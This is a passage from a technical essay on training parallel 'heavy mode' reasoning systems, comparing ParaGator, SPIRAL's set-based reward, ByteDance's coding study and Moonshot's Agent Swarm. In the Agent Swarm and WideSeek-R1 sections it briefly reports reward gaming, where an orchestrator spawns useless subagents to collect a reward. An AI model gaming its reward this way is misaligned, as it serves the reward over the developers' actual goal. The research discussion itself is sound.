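The benefit of training both stages depended on how the threads were rewarded. When they were rewarded for their own correctness, the jointly trained model scored 27.5% after three rounds, below the 31.5% of the model trained only on merging. Rewarding the threads for pass@k instead raised the score to 34.0%. The two jointly trained versions differ only in that reward, so this is the most informative comparison in the study. The pass@k reward also increased variety, as intended. Averaged over the four sets, pass@4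 was 37.2% for ParaGator's threads and 33.2% for those rewarded for their own correctness.

It is harder to tell how much the fresh threads helped. Aggarwal and colleagues describe a version that trains only the aggregator, on fresh threads instead of stored ones, but they leave it out of their results tables.

They also argue that the variety of the threads limits how much merging can improve accuracy. In their tests, two 4-billion-parameter models merged their own threads over several rounds without extra training, and accuracy never rose above the pass@4 of the first threads. A trained aggregator may be able to exceed that limit. On the Harvard-MIT contest, the model trained only to merge scored 12.1% after one round, although its threads had a pass@4 of 9.0%. Unless it was given more than four threads at a time, it must have solved some problems that its threads had not.

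The second experiment used 30,000 questions from Principia, the researchers' own collection of university-level mathematics and physics questions. Half of the answers were numbers, and half were mathematical objects such as matrices and equations. The researchers again trained Qwen3-4B-Base, along with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which had already been trained extensively. The scores are percentages for merged answers. PrincipiaBench is the test that matches Principia, and the contest scores are averages over three mathematics contests.

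| What training updated | Base model, PrincipiaBench | Base model, contests | Instruct model, PrincipiaBench | Instruct model, contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.5 | 9.0 | 48.8 | 51.4 |
| Threads only | 29.2 | 23.4 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Aggregator only, on stored threads | 21.2 | 18.3 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| Both, threads rewarded for own correctness | 30.4 | 23.3 | 58.7 | 58.9 |
| Both (ParaGator) | 33.8 | 23.7 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

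With the stronger model, ParaGator lost its lead on PrincipiaBench, where joint training with individual correctness did slightly better. Its lead on the contests grew from less than half a point to about 2.4 points, but only because of AIME 2025, where it scored 71.2% and the next best method 64.2%. On each of the other two contests, another method beat it. AIME has 30 problems, so a seven-point lead is about two problems.

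Training the threads in the ordinary way and merging them with a prompt also worked surprisingly well. With the instruct model, this method came within about one point of ParaGator on PrincipiaBench and within three points on the contests. Joint training therefore looks like a modest improvement for a developer with a strong model.

### Rewarding a whole set of threads

Pass@k makes a thread's reward depend on the other threads. Set reinforcement learning extends this idea to any score a developer can give a group of answers. Several of the Stanford researchers who later developed SPIRAL introduced it in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The model samples $n$ answers to a problem $x$, a function $f(x, y_1, \dots, y_n)$ scores the whole set, and every answer in the set receives that score as its training signal.

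The score $f$ has to depend on the answers as a group, because averaging their individual rewards would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2025 study scores a set as $\bar{r} \times d$, where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward and $d$ measures how diverse the answers are. Because the two factors multiply, a set of four answers scores poorly if they are all correct but use the same method, or if they are different but all wrong. A wrong answer that uses a new method can still become more probable if it raises the score of its set.

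A direct implementation would need many complete sets of answers for every problem, which takes a lot of compute. Orney and colleagues reduce the compute by sampling one pool of answers and forming overlapping sets from it, a technique Hamid and colleagues later adopted for SPIRAL. To measure diversity, Orney and colleagues have a language model sort the answers by strategy. Their method raised pass@k on mathematical tests by up to 20%, and voting also improved more as the number of threads grew.

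Poly-EPO has no trained aggregator, and the developer has to decide in advance what counts as a different strategy. But diversity is valuable in a heavy mode only if it improves the merged answer. Two threads may use different methods and still be equally useless to the aggregator, or use the same method and complement each other because each handles a different step more carefully.

### The two parts of SPIRAL's gradient

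SPIRAL scores a set of threads by the chance that the model writes a correct merged answer after reading them, rather than by a measure of their diversity.

The training rule follows from the end-to-end objective given earlier, the expected reward $r(x, y_*)$ of a merged answer $y_*$. Take the case in which one model, with parameters $\theta$, writes both the threads and the merged answer. The probability of the whole process is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

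$$p_\theta(y_{1:n}, y_* \mid x) = \pi_\theta(y_* \mid x, y_{1:n}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The reward depends on the text that the model wrote and not directly on $\theta$. Training can therefore raise the expected reward $J$ only by making well-rewarded processes more probable. The standard identity for this is $\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}[\, r \, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta \,]$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the gradient splits into two terms:

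$$\nabla_\theta J = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[ r(x, y_*) \sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \Big]}_{\text{threads}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[ r(x, y_*)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_* \mid x, y_{1:n}) \Big]}_{\text{merged answer}}$$

The second term is ordinary reinforcement learning on the merged answer, with the threads as part of the prompt. In the first term, the same set of threads could lead to many different merged answers, so Hamid and colleagues average over them and replace $r$ with

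$$f(x, y_{1:n}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_* \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{1:n})}\big[\, r(x, y_*) \,\big]$$

The first term is then set reinforcement learning with $f$ as the score of the set. The same number multiplies every thread's gradient, so the threads share one signal. That signal includes no separate check of whether an individual thread reached the right answer.

Aggregator-only training keeps the second term of this gradient and drops the first. ParaGator also keeps the second term, but it replaces $f$ with pass@k in the first. If a developer uses two separate models, the first term updates the model that writes the threads, and the second updates the aggregator.

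A more precise way to assign credit would be to remove one thread and see how much the result changes. A program can do this for voting by recounting the votes without that thread, but for synthesis the aggregator would have to write new answers each time. Hamid and colleagues also point out that the benefit may come from a combination of threads. If one thread proves the first half of a theorem and another proves the second half, removing either would ruin the merged answer, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit.

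### One training step

In the SPIRAL experiments, a training step for one problem works as follows:

1. The model writes eight threads.
2. A program draws four different sets of four threads from the eight, at random. A thread can belong to several sets.
3. The model reads each set and writes four merged answers to it, or 16 in total.
4. The program checks the 16 merged answers. A set's score is the share of its four merged answers that are right.
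5. The program subtracts the average score of all the sets from each set's score to get the set's advantage. Each thread receives the average advantage of the sets that contain it.
6. Each merged answer receives its own reward minus the average reward for its set. The program then updates the model on the threads and the merged answers together.

If $\mathcal{G}(y)$ is the collection of sets that contain thread $y$, $\hat f(G)$ is the score of set $G$ and $\bar f$ is the average score, the thread's advantage is

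$$A(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}(y)|} \sum_{G \in \mathcal{G}(y)} \big( \hat f(G) - \bar f \big)$$

A smaller example with four threads and three sets of two shows the arithmetic.

| Set | Correct merged answers | Score | Set's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads 1 and 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
| Threads 1 and 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| Threads 2 and 4 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0 |

The average score is 0.5. Thread 1 belongs to the best set and the worst one, so its advantage is (0.25 − 0.25) / 2 = 0. Thread 2 belongs to the best set and an average one, so its advantage is (0.25 + 0) / 2 = +0.125. Threads 3 and 4 each belong to only one set, so their advantages are that set's, −0.25 for thread 3 and 0 for thread 4.

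The model therefore becomes more likely to write threads like thread 2 and less likely to write threads like thread 3. This is reasonable, because thread 1 produced good answers when merged with thread 2 and poor ones when merged with thread 3. But the evidence against thread 3 comes from only four merged answers.

The merged answers get their advantages separately, by comparison with other answers merged from the same set of threads. In the set of threads 1 and 3, the one correct merged answer gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75. In the set of threads 1 and 2, each correct answer gets only +0.25. Training thus reinforces the aggregator most strongly when it produces a correct answer from poor threads. If the program compared merged answers across sets instead, the aggregator would get credit for being given good threads. Hamid and colleagues found that comparing within each set also made the training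 signal much less noisy.

Orney and colleagues justify the averaging mathematically by proving that the resulting update, averaged over many samples, points in the same direction as the exact gradient. Their proof assumes that the order of the threads in a set doesn't matter. A language model's answer can depend on the order of its input, so Hamid and colleagues extend the proof to ordered sets. Their program still draws unordered sets so that the aggregator receives more varied combinations.

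Drawing only a few sets can leave a thread out of all of them, so that it receives no update. With four random sets of four out of eight threads, this happens to a given thread about 6% of the time. There must also be at least two sets, because a single set's score could be compared only with itself and every thread would get zero.

### What SPIRAL achieved

Hamid and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a filtered mixture of three collections of mathematics problems. For comparison, they trained the same model with GRPO, rewarding each thread for its own answer.

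Both methods could generate at most 98,304 tokens per problem during training. SPIRAL divided these among eight threads and 16 merged answers, each up to 4,096 tokens long. GRPO divided them among 12 threads of up to 8,192 tokens each. GRPO could therefore train the model on threads twice as long, but it did not train the model to merge them.

The SPIRAL model's threads covered more problems than the GRPO model's. Its efficiency, measured by pass@k, was up to 11 times as high, which presumably means it needed as little as one eleventh of the attempts to solve the same share of problems at least once. Its word choice when writing threads also narrowed more slowly during training.

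The researchers then tested merging over several rounds with recursive self-aggregation, keeping a population of eight threads and merging them in groups of four. SPIRAL's accuracy was up to 13.5% higher in this test according to the body of the paper, and up to 15% higher according to the abstract. The training had included only one merging step, so what the model learned carried over to several rounds of merging.

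By contrast, the two models scored about the same as each other with voting and with a single thread. Together with the pass@k result, this suggests that SPIRAL's extra correct answers were mostly minority answers, which a vote discards but an aggregator that compares the threads can find. A user who asked either model for one ordinary answer would notice little difference.

These results show that end-to-end training of a heavy mode can work on a small model. They are much weaker evidence that the first term of the gradient is responsible. The only other training method in the comparison was GRPO, which doesn't teach merging. Venkatraman and colleagues also improved recursive self-aggregation by training a model to merge, with frozen threads and no reward for helping the aggregator. SPIRAL's gain in the comparison with GRPO might therefore come mostly from the second term.

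The pass@k result is better evidence for the first term because it involves no merging. But when one model both produces the threads and merges them, training it to merge can change the threads too, as Aggarwal and colleagues found with their aggregator-only version. Standard GRPO is also known to reduce variety, so a method can beat it on pass@k without using the merged answer, as Poly-EPO does. Testing a version of SPIRAL without the first term would settle the matter, but Hamid and colleagues do not report such a test.

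Two details of the set-up make the system less purely end-to-end than the objective suggests. First, the researchers cancelled the positive advantage of any text above a target length to stop answers from growing too long. Second, some of the aggregator's behaviour comes from its prompt. The researchers want the model to start afresh when no thread is promising, but they prompt it to check each thread and combine the valid parts so that it doesn't ignore the threads.

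Hamid and colleagues suggest two extensions. A developer could reward sets of every size, so that the model learns to work with any number of threads, or include several rounds of merging in training. Both would need many more merged answers for each problem.

### Models that branch within one response

A related group of projects trains models to fork and rejoin inside a single response. In *ThreadWeaver*'s approach, the model can emit a "spawn" action to start several branches that cannot read each other, and a later "join" action brings their results back into the main line of reasoning. *Native Parallel Reasoner* (2025) trains this ability in three stages: reinforcement learning first teaches the model the branching format, imitation of its own outputs then makes the format stable, and a final round of reinforcement learning improves the reasoning. A reward for the final answer can reach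 the branches fairly easily because they are all parts of the response that earned it. A heavy mode instead runs separate, complete attempts, so its developer has to work out how to share the reward among them. The success of branching models therefore doesn't show that the products use end-to-end training.

### Has any product used it?

No developer appears to have reported training a released heavy mode end to end, in the sense used here. Google comes closest, mentioning "novel reinforcement learning techniques" for Deep Think. But these techniques may only have taught the model to write longer threads, and Google does not identify a reward for merged answers in the part of its model card about them.

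If Google used end-to-end training for the August 2025 version of Deep Think, it would have needed its own method, because the first of the Stanford studies appeared a month later. Google DeepMind later granted the SPIRAL project computing time. That shows some interest in the research, but companies support much academic work that never reaches a product.

Among released models, LongCat has the clearest description of training for a heavy mode. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* describes additional reinforcement learning only for the summary phase. In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues say that reinforcement learning designed for heavy modes could be "a superior optimization paradigm", but in their own experiment they trained only the merging.

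The published research therefore makes end-to-end training a realistic option for a large laboratory, and the narrowing of threads gives developers a good reason to try it. The companies' silence is weak evidence either way. But the direct experimental support comes from one study of a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, which is a limited basis for inferring that Deep Think or GPT Pro works the same way.

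## Whether joint training beats separate training

Joint training here means any method that updates the threads and the later steps in one run, whether or not they share a reward. It is more work than training an aggregator on stored threads, so a developer needs evidence that it improves the answers. So far there is little evidence. The largest direct comparison, by ByteDance, found a difference of about one percentage point, and the smaller studies that report bigger gains changed several things at once.

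### ByteDance's programming study

*Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, dated 3 April 2026, compares joint and separate training. The researchers trained Seed-OSS-36B-Base, an open ByteDance model with 36 billion parameters, on about 10,000 programming-contest problems. They evaluated it on AetherCode, which has 456 problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. A program counts as correct only if it passes every test.

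Their heavy mode works as follows:

1. Each of up to 16 threads starts by writing a program.
2. The same model checks the program eight times. Each check gives reasons and a verdict, correct or incorrect.
3. If all eight verdicts are positive, the thread stops. Otherwise the system picks one negative verdict at random, and the model reads it and writes a refined program. A thread can go through 16 rounds of this.
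4. The system counts the positive verdicts for every program from every thread and round, and returns the program with the most. Ties go to the earlier round, because a mistaken verdict can lead the model to spoil a correct program.

At the largest setting this takes 7.6 million tokens per problem on average.

The model first learned to check programs, by reinforcement learning on about 160,000 stored examples. The researchers then trained two versions of it. The separately trained version learned to write programs from bare problems, with no reinforcement learning on refining programs or on checking programs it had just written. The jointly trained version practised the whole sequence of writing, checking and refining.

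With a single program and no checking, the separately trained version solved 38% of the problems and the jointly trained version 34%. The jointly trained version caught up at about 2 million tokens per problem. At the largest budget, it solved about 61% and the separately trained version about 60%.

One point on this test is about five problems, too few to show that either version is better. The gains from extra computation are more informative. They were 27 points for the jointly trained version and 22 for the other, which suggests that joint training taught the model to make better use of the checks. But the jointly trained version started lower, so it also had more fairly easy problems left to solve.

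The separately trained version may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers used an earlier checkpoint of it because the final one wrote more than 100,000 tokens per program and was too slow to run for many rounds. They also do not report matching the two versions' training compute.

The choice of training algorithm mattered far more than the choice between joint and separate training. A jointly trained version that used a different algorithm reached only about 51%. The researchers ran it with at most eight threads and eight rounds, but it also scored well below the others at similar budgets. The algorithms differ in the average they subtract from each reward. Suppose 40% of programs and 90% of verdicts are right, and there are equally many of each. The weaker algorithm subtracts one overall average, here 0.65, so a correct verdict and a correct program both get an advantage of +0.35.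 The better one subtracts a separate average for each turn, so a correct verdict gets +0.1, because most verdicts are correct, and a correct program gets +0.6.

### What ByteDance trained "end to end"

The researchers call the joint version end-to-end, but each turn learns only from its own immediate reward. If $y_t$ is the text that the model writes at turn $t$ and $x$ is the problem, the reward is

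$$r_t = \begin{cases} \text{exec}(x, y_t) & \text{if the turn writes or refines a program} \\ \mathbf{1}\big[\text{verdict}(y_t) = \text{exec}(x, y_{t-1})\big] & \text{if the turn checks one} \end{cases}$$

where exec is 1 if the program passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose a thread writes a faulty program, finds the fault, repairs it and confirms the repair. The four rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The first program gets nothing for having been easy to repair.

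The researchers suggest that this could be changed by giving each turn the discounted sum of its own and later rewards, $R_t = \sum_{k \ge t} \gamma^{k-t} r_k$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the faulty program in the example would earn 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.875. They set $\gamma$ to 0 to avoid adding another sensitive setting, and left the idea for future work.

The final choice among threads is made by a fixed vote count and is not part of training. Each training example is a single thread, with one verdict per check instead of eight. No token is trained on the merged answer's reward, so this is at most co-training with separate rewards. The one-point result therefore doesn't show what strictly end-to-end training would achieve.

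It also concerns refinement more than parallelism. One thread with 16 rounds reached about 55% with 500,000 tokens. Running 16 such threads added about six points but used roughly 15 times the tokens.

In a further test with eight threads and no refinement, at least one program was correct on about 54% of the problems. The system returned a correct program on 43% of them when the checker gave one verdict per program, and on 48% when it gave eight. The researchers conclude that the model's ability to tell correct programs from incorrect ones is the main bottleneck, and they suggest training it longer on checking. This supports the view that developers should work on the aggregator first.

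### What the smaller studies leave mixed together

SPIRAL comes closer to strict end-to-end training, but its lead over its baseline may come mostly from learning to merge, which the baseline was not trained to do. In an appendix, Hamid and colleagues derive the equations for using one model to write threads and another to merge them. They did not run that version, which would have allowed a clean test of joint against separate training.

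Aggarwal and colleagues report aggregator-only results for stored threads but not for fresh ones. So when ParaGator beats the aggregator-only model, the reason could be that its threads were trained, that its aggregator reads fresh threads, or both.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests that a judge's practice material can matter by itself. The researchers varied only whose solutions a 32-billion-parameter judge practised on, then used its scores as the reward for training a 1.7-billion-parameter model.

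| Judge's practice material | Small model's average on five mathematics contests |
|---|---|
| None (prompted judge) | 41.9 |
| Solutions by a Llama model | 41.1 |
| Solutions by a larger Qwen model | 40.4 |
| Solutions by the small model itself | 43.4 |

Practice on another model's solutions was slightly worse than no practice. These differences are small, and they come from a judge rather than an aggregator. Still, an aggregator could plausibly gain a point or two from reading the right kind of threads, even without a shared reward.

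Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same reasoning in *V1*. They trained one model both to solve problems and to compare pairs of its own current solutions, so that its comparing kept pace with its solving. Each skill had its own learning signal. When the model then chose among several solutions, this method gained 7–9% over ordinary reinforcement learning, and also over a joint method in which the model rated each solution alone. Both methods in the second comparison use joint training, so the gain there must come from how the model learned to judge, not from joint training itself.

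Joint training can even do worse than training one part alone. In *JoMoHa* (2026), one model solves tasks while another writes the harness, the software that runs the solver. Training only the solver's weights gave a score of 89.5%, and training both models gave 88.5%. The score rose to 97.0% only with four added ways of coordinating the two. Like ByteDance's failed algorithm, this suggests that joint training may do poorly because of how it was carried out. Separate training may likewise do better only because nobody has tuned the joint alternative.

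### Where a shared reward should help

The theoretical case for training the threads rests on redundancy. *OPE* puts it in terms of information. If $P_1, \dots, P_N$ are the threads, $Q$ is the question and $Y$ is the right answer, the information that the threads carry about the answer is

$$I(P_{1:N};\, Y \mid Q) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} I(P_i;\, Y \mid P_{1:i-1},\, Q)$$

Each term is what one more thread adds to the earlier ones, so later terms shrink towards zero if the threads repeat each other.

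The supporting experiment is less convincing. The researchers sampled 256 threads from a 7-billion-parameter model for each problem in the 2025 Harvard-MIT contest. Voting stopped improving after about 20 threads, while the share of problems with at least one correct thread kept rising. They conclude that redundant threads limit how much aggregation can improve. But the later threads were still adding correct answers, which voting missed and a better aggregator might have found. The result therefore supports training the aggregator at least as much as training the threads.

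Ordinary reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. In ByteDance's study, the version that had only learned to check solved just under 60% of the problems at least once in 256 attempts. After training on writing programs, with each program rewarded for its own correctness, it solved about 73%. The researchers suggest that programming offers more distinct solutions to discover than mathematics does.

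Whether a shared reward helps probably depends on whether one thread can succeed alone. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, trained teams of four small models that could send each other messages. In one task, each agent held a private number and the team had to list all four in order. Teams with a shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 13% when each agent was rewarded only for its own list. Under individual rewards, many agents stopped sending their numbers because doing so helped only the others. In the other task, the agents searched copies of the same maze and any of them could find the exit alone, so individual rewards worked about as well as the shared one.

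A contest problem given to a heavy mode is more like the maze. Every thread has the whole question and can reach the answer alone, so rewarding each thread for its own correctness may be enough. A research question that needs many facts falls in between. An individual reward encourages each thread to report the facts it finds, but not to look where the other threads don't. A shared reward could encourage that, so it should help more on such questions than on the mathematics problems researchers have mostly used. This is an inference from two toy tasks, using models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and one training run per condition. Heavy modes also differ from these tasks in that their threads do not send messages.

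### An experiment that would decide it

No published study appears to compare aggregator-only training with strict end-to-end training at equal compute. Such a study would need at least four versions, all starting from the same model and using the same problems.

| Version | Reward for the threads | Reward for the aggregator |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregator only | None; threads frozen | Merged answer |
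| Own correctness | Each thread's own answer | Merged answer |
| Pass@k | Success of groups of threads | Merged answer |
| End to end | Merged answer | Merged answer |

The last three versions differ only in what the threads are rewarded for. If the end-to-end version beat the other two, the shared reward would be the likely cause. If all three beat the aggregator-only version by the same amount, the benefit would come from training the threads, regardless of the reward.

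The model that writes the threads and the aggregator should have separate weights, as in the equations in Hamid and colleagues' appendix. Otherwise, training the aggregator also changes the threads. Separate weights also prevent stale threads, since a frozen model keeps writing the same kind of threads that the researchers stored.

*UnifiedPlayers* (2026) is a useful model for designing a test of joint against separate training, although its roles are different. It trained a 4-billion-parameter model to plan tasks, carry them out and evaluate the results. It always trained the role that carries out tasks, and trained or froze the planner and the evaluator in all four combinations, with three runs of each. On mathematics, training the planner added 2.5 points and training the evaluator added 3.3, while the interaction between them added only 0.4. But when it froze a role, it did not use the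 saved computation elsewhere. A developer who froze the threads would use it, for example on more merged answers or more problems, so a fair test should allow that to keep total compute equal.

The researchers could also swap the parts after training. *Reach or Solve?* (2026) had one version of a model begin a task and another finish it. On a trip-planning test, using a finisher trained with reinforcement learning instead of one trained without it improved results two to three times as much when the version that began the task had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The stronger finisher could help only if the first version left the task possible to finish. An aggregator depends on its threads in a similar way.

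For a heavy mode, let $s_{EE}$ be the score when both threads and aggregator come from end-to-end training and $s_{SS}$ the score when both come from the aggregator-only version. In the mixed pairs, the first letter refers to the threads. The part of the gain that depends on the two having learned together is

$$I = (s_{EE} - s_{ES}) - (s_{SE} - s_{SS})$$

Suppose the scores are $s_{SS} = 60$, $s_{SE} = 61$, $s_{ES} = 63$ and $s_{EE} = 67$. Then $I = 4 - 1 = 3$, so three points of the seven-point gain come from the fit between threads and aggregator. If $I$ were zero, the end-to-end threads would be better for any aggregator, and a developer might be able to get them by a simpler method.

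The test set would have to be much larger than usual. If two systems disagree on a tenth of the problems, the standard error of the gap between their scores on 456 problems is about 1.5 points. Detecting a one-point gap with reasonable confidence would take about 4,000 problems, or many repeated attempts at fewer. Each version would also need several training runs, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

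### From small models to products

The result for a frontier model is hard to predict from the studies so far. Hamid and colleagues used a 4-billion-parameter model and trained only a small set of added weights, a common way to save computation. ParaGator's advantage mostly shrank when Aggarwal and colleagues started from a stronger model, and strong models can already merge answers well from a prompt. Both facts suggest that joint training will help less at the frontier. But large laboratories can use more computation per question, and ByteDance's jointly trained version did best when given more.

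For many products, the token budget could determine whether joint or separate training works better. Eight threads of 65,000 tokens use about half a million tokens, and at that budget ByteDance's separately trained version was still ahead of the jointly trained one. Joint training looks more attractive for a system that uses many millions of tokens on one research problem than for one that answers a subscriber's everyday questions.

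If a developer uses one set of weights for both modes, as OpenAI says it does for GPT-5.5 Pro, a four-point loss on single answers would also affect everyone who uses the standard mode. The loss is not inevitable. With their stronger starting model, Aggarwal and colleagues measured single-thread accuracy on mathematics contests at 53.8% for ParaGator and 54.2% for ordinary reinforcement learning, and SPIRAL's single threads were about as accurate as its baseline's. These results also suggest no benefit for standard users.

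To make a product cheaper, a developer can use weaker models for the threads and a stronger one for the merging, which Lee and colleagues recommend as a practical way to divide a budget. Training a single model for both roles rules this out, though two separate models could still be trained on a shared reward.

There is even less evidence from outside mathematics and programming. *KARL* includes business questions, which are closer to what customers ask. On these, training the threads and prompting a model to merge their answers produced cumulative gains, but nobody yet knows whether joint training would have added more.

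## Whether one reward can train many threads at an acceptable cost

Even if joint training improves merged answers by a point or two, a developer still has to keep it stable and pay for it. Moonshot AI decided against it for Agent Swarm, a mode of its Kimi K2.5 model in which a lead agent hands parts of a task to many subagents. Moonshot trained only the lead agent. In its technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the company explains that it avoided "end-to-end co-optimization" because it is unclear which agent deserves credit for a result and because training is unstable.

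### Why Moonshot froze the subagents

Moonshot calls the lead agent an orchestrator. At each stage, the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or creates a group of subagents that work in parallel. The subagents are fixed copies of the model from earlier in its training. Training treats their reports as outside information, like a web page the orchestrator has read, and trains only on the orchestrator's tokens.

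Moonshot argues that whether the final answer is right does not show how well each subagent did. Suppose ten subagents each look up one company's revenue, and one gets it wrong. If the orchestrator catches the error, a shared reward reinforces the bad search along with the nine good ones. If it misses the error, the same reward discourages all ten searches.

Freezing the subagents also means that the orchestrator learns to manage a team that does not change from one update to the next. Moonshot argues for this choice on principle, but its account of the method includes no trial of a jointly trained swarm. The worry about stability has some outside support. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, cites a study, Dr. MAS, that documented unstable training when researchers applied plain GRPO to several agents at once.

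The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The last term scores the final result. The first rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because otherwise it tends to do everything alone, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. But that reward can lead the orchestrator to create many useless subagents just to collect it, so the middle term rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Moonshot gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so that by the end of training only the final result is rewarded.

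Moonshot also limits each run by its "critical steps", which count only the slowest subagent at each stage:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)} \Big)$$

If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents take 5, 5 and 40, the stage takes 41 critical steps. Dividing the subagents' 50 steps into 17, 17 and 16 would reduce that to 18. The orchestrator therefore gains from dividing work evenly, and extra subagents don't help unless they shorten the longest branch.

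### What the swarm gained, and what later Kimi models changed

Moonshot compared the swarm with a single K2.5 agent on three tests. In one, WideSearch, a system compiles large tables of facts. Its F1 score combines the share of required entries it found with the share of its entries that were right.

| Test | Single agent | Agent Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
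| Moonshot's own swarm test | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, where the swarm's gain was large, a single agent that discarded its old history when its context filled up scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's advantage there probably comes from giving each subagent a fresh context. The comparison also doesn't show how well an untrained orchestrator would have done with the same subagents.

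Moonshot AI seems to have kept the design through two new models. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, raised the limit from 100 subagents to 300. The swarm now runs on Kimi K3, and Moonshot AI's help page, *Agent Swarm*, still describes the method as "Freeze the Players, Train Only the Coach". But Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, the earlier version of that page, has nearly the same text, so Moonshot may have updated the model's name without revisiting the description. In its launch post for K3, Moonshot AI mentions an analysis that used more than 20 subagents at once but does not explain how the company trained them to work together. Zhang treats the higher limits in K2.6 as evidence about the product's scale, not about a new training method.

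Some later research takes the same approach. *E³-Orch* (2026) updates only the orchestrator. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) adds feedback from the subagents to the orchestrator's training, because the final reward arrives only after many subagents have finished.

### A small team trained together

Unlike Moonshot, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *WideSeek-R1*, used one 4-billion-parameter model for the lead agent and its subagents, and trained both on the reward for the final table. Every token from every agent in a run received the same advantage. They chose this simple rule partly because they thought more complex ways of sharing credit might lead the agents to exploit the reward.

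They did make one correction, which was to average over the agents in each run. Otherwise, a run with 20 subagents would dominate the update because it produces far more text than a run with two. Averaging also made a common failure less frequent, in which the lead agent kept creating subagents without improving the answer. Moonshot dealt with a similar failure by adding a reward.

On WideSearch, the trained team scored 40.0%, against 31.2% for an untrained team of Qwen3-4B agents and 28.1% for the researchers' single-agent variant. These figures show that joint training on one reward can be stable for a small model, but they do not separate the benefit of training the subagents from that of training the lead agent. Joint training may be harder at Moonshot's scale. According to Zhang, most published methods train on runs of 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot reports up to 1,500 for K2.5, and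 longer runs make it harder to trace the result to any one decision.

Both systems divide a task into different parts, whereas the threads of a heavy mode, such as the one Moonshot offered for Kimi K2 Thinking, all attempt the same question. A subtask usually has no answer key, so Moonshot's middle term can reward a subagent only for completing it. Threads in a heavy mode are easier to grade because a program can check each answer against the known solution. But a correct answer does not necessarily help the aggregator, and end-to-end training depends on measuring how much each thread helps.

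### How much one thread matters

Take a question with two possible answers, a heavy mode that votes, and threads that are each right 40% of the time. A thread changes the outcome only if the others split evenly. With nine threads, the other eight must split four to four, which happens with probability

$$\binom{8}{4}\, 0.4^4 \times 0.6^4 \approx 0.23$$

With 33 threads, the other 32 must split 16 to 16, and the probability falls to about 0.07. This is also the average difference in reward between a right thread and a wrong one. If each thread were rewarded for its own answer, the difference would be 1.

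| Reward for each thread | Average advantage if right | Average advantage if wrong | How often a right thread gets a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own correctness | +0.60 | −0.40 | Never |
| Majority of 9 is right | +0.14 | −0.09 | 59% |
| Majority of 33 is right | +0.04 | −0.03 | 84% |

On average, training still moves the model in the right direction, but the signal is weak compared with the noise. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, enlarges both equally, so a developer needs more samples to compensate. In this example, a developer using sets of 33 would need about five and a half times as many threads in total as one using sets of nine to get an equally clear signal.

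The dilution also depends on the aggregator. If it always recognised a correct solution, a correct thread would affect the shared reward only when all the others were wrong. With nine threads that are each right 40% of the time, the other eight are all wrong in fewer than 2% of cases. If each thread were right only 5% of the time, they would all be wrong in 66% of cases. With a good aggregator, a shared reward therefore carries little information about each thread on easy problems and much more on hard ones, so the choice of training problems could matter as much as the method.

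### What averaging over sets can repair

Hamid and colleagues address dilution by averaging each thread's credit over several overlapping sets. This helps in cases like the earlier sum, where threads A, B and C get 17 and D and E get the right answer, 42. A single vote among all five returns 17, so D and E receive the same reward as the others.

Suppose the program now takes a separate vote in each of the ten possible sets of three threads. Only the three sets that contain both D and E return 42, so the average score is 0.3. D belongs to six sets, of which three succeed, so its advantage is 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2. A also belongs to six, but only one succeeds, so its advantage is about −0.13. The same five threads now give a useful signal because the program has scored each one alongside different threads.

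The extra votes take almost no compute, but with synthesis the model must write new merged answers for every set. A pool of eight threads contains 70 sets of four, so writing four merged answers for each would require 280. Hamid and colleagues sample only four sets, for a total of 16 merged answers. If a set leads to a correct answer half the time, a score based on four merged answers has a standard error of 0.25, which can be as large as the differences between sets.

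Small sets give each thread more influence, but they also train the threads to work in small groups. If a developer trains with sets of four and sells a mode with 32 threads, the same behavior may not help. Averaging over sets also doesn't identify the useful part of a thread, since every token in it still gets the same advantage. ByteDance avoided much of this problem by rewarding each turn immediately for its own result, but turns then got no credit for helping later ones.

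### When an approach disappears

Averaging can only compare threads that the model writes. If training has made an approach very rare, few sets will include it, and the reward cannot make it common again.

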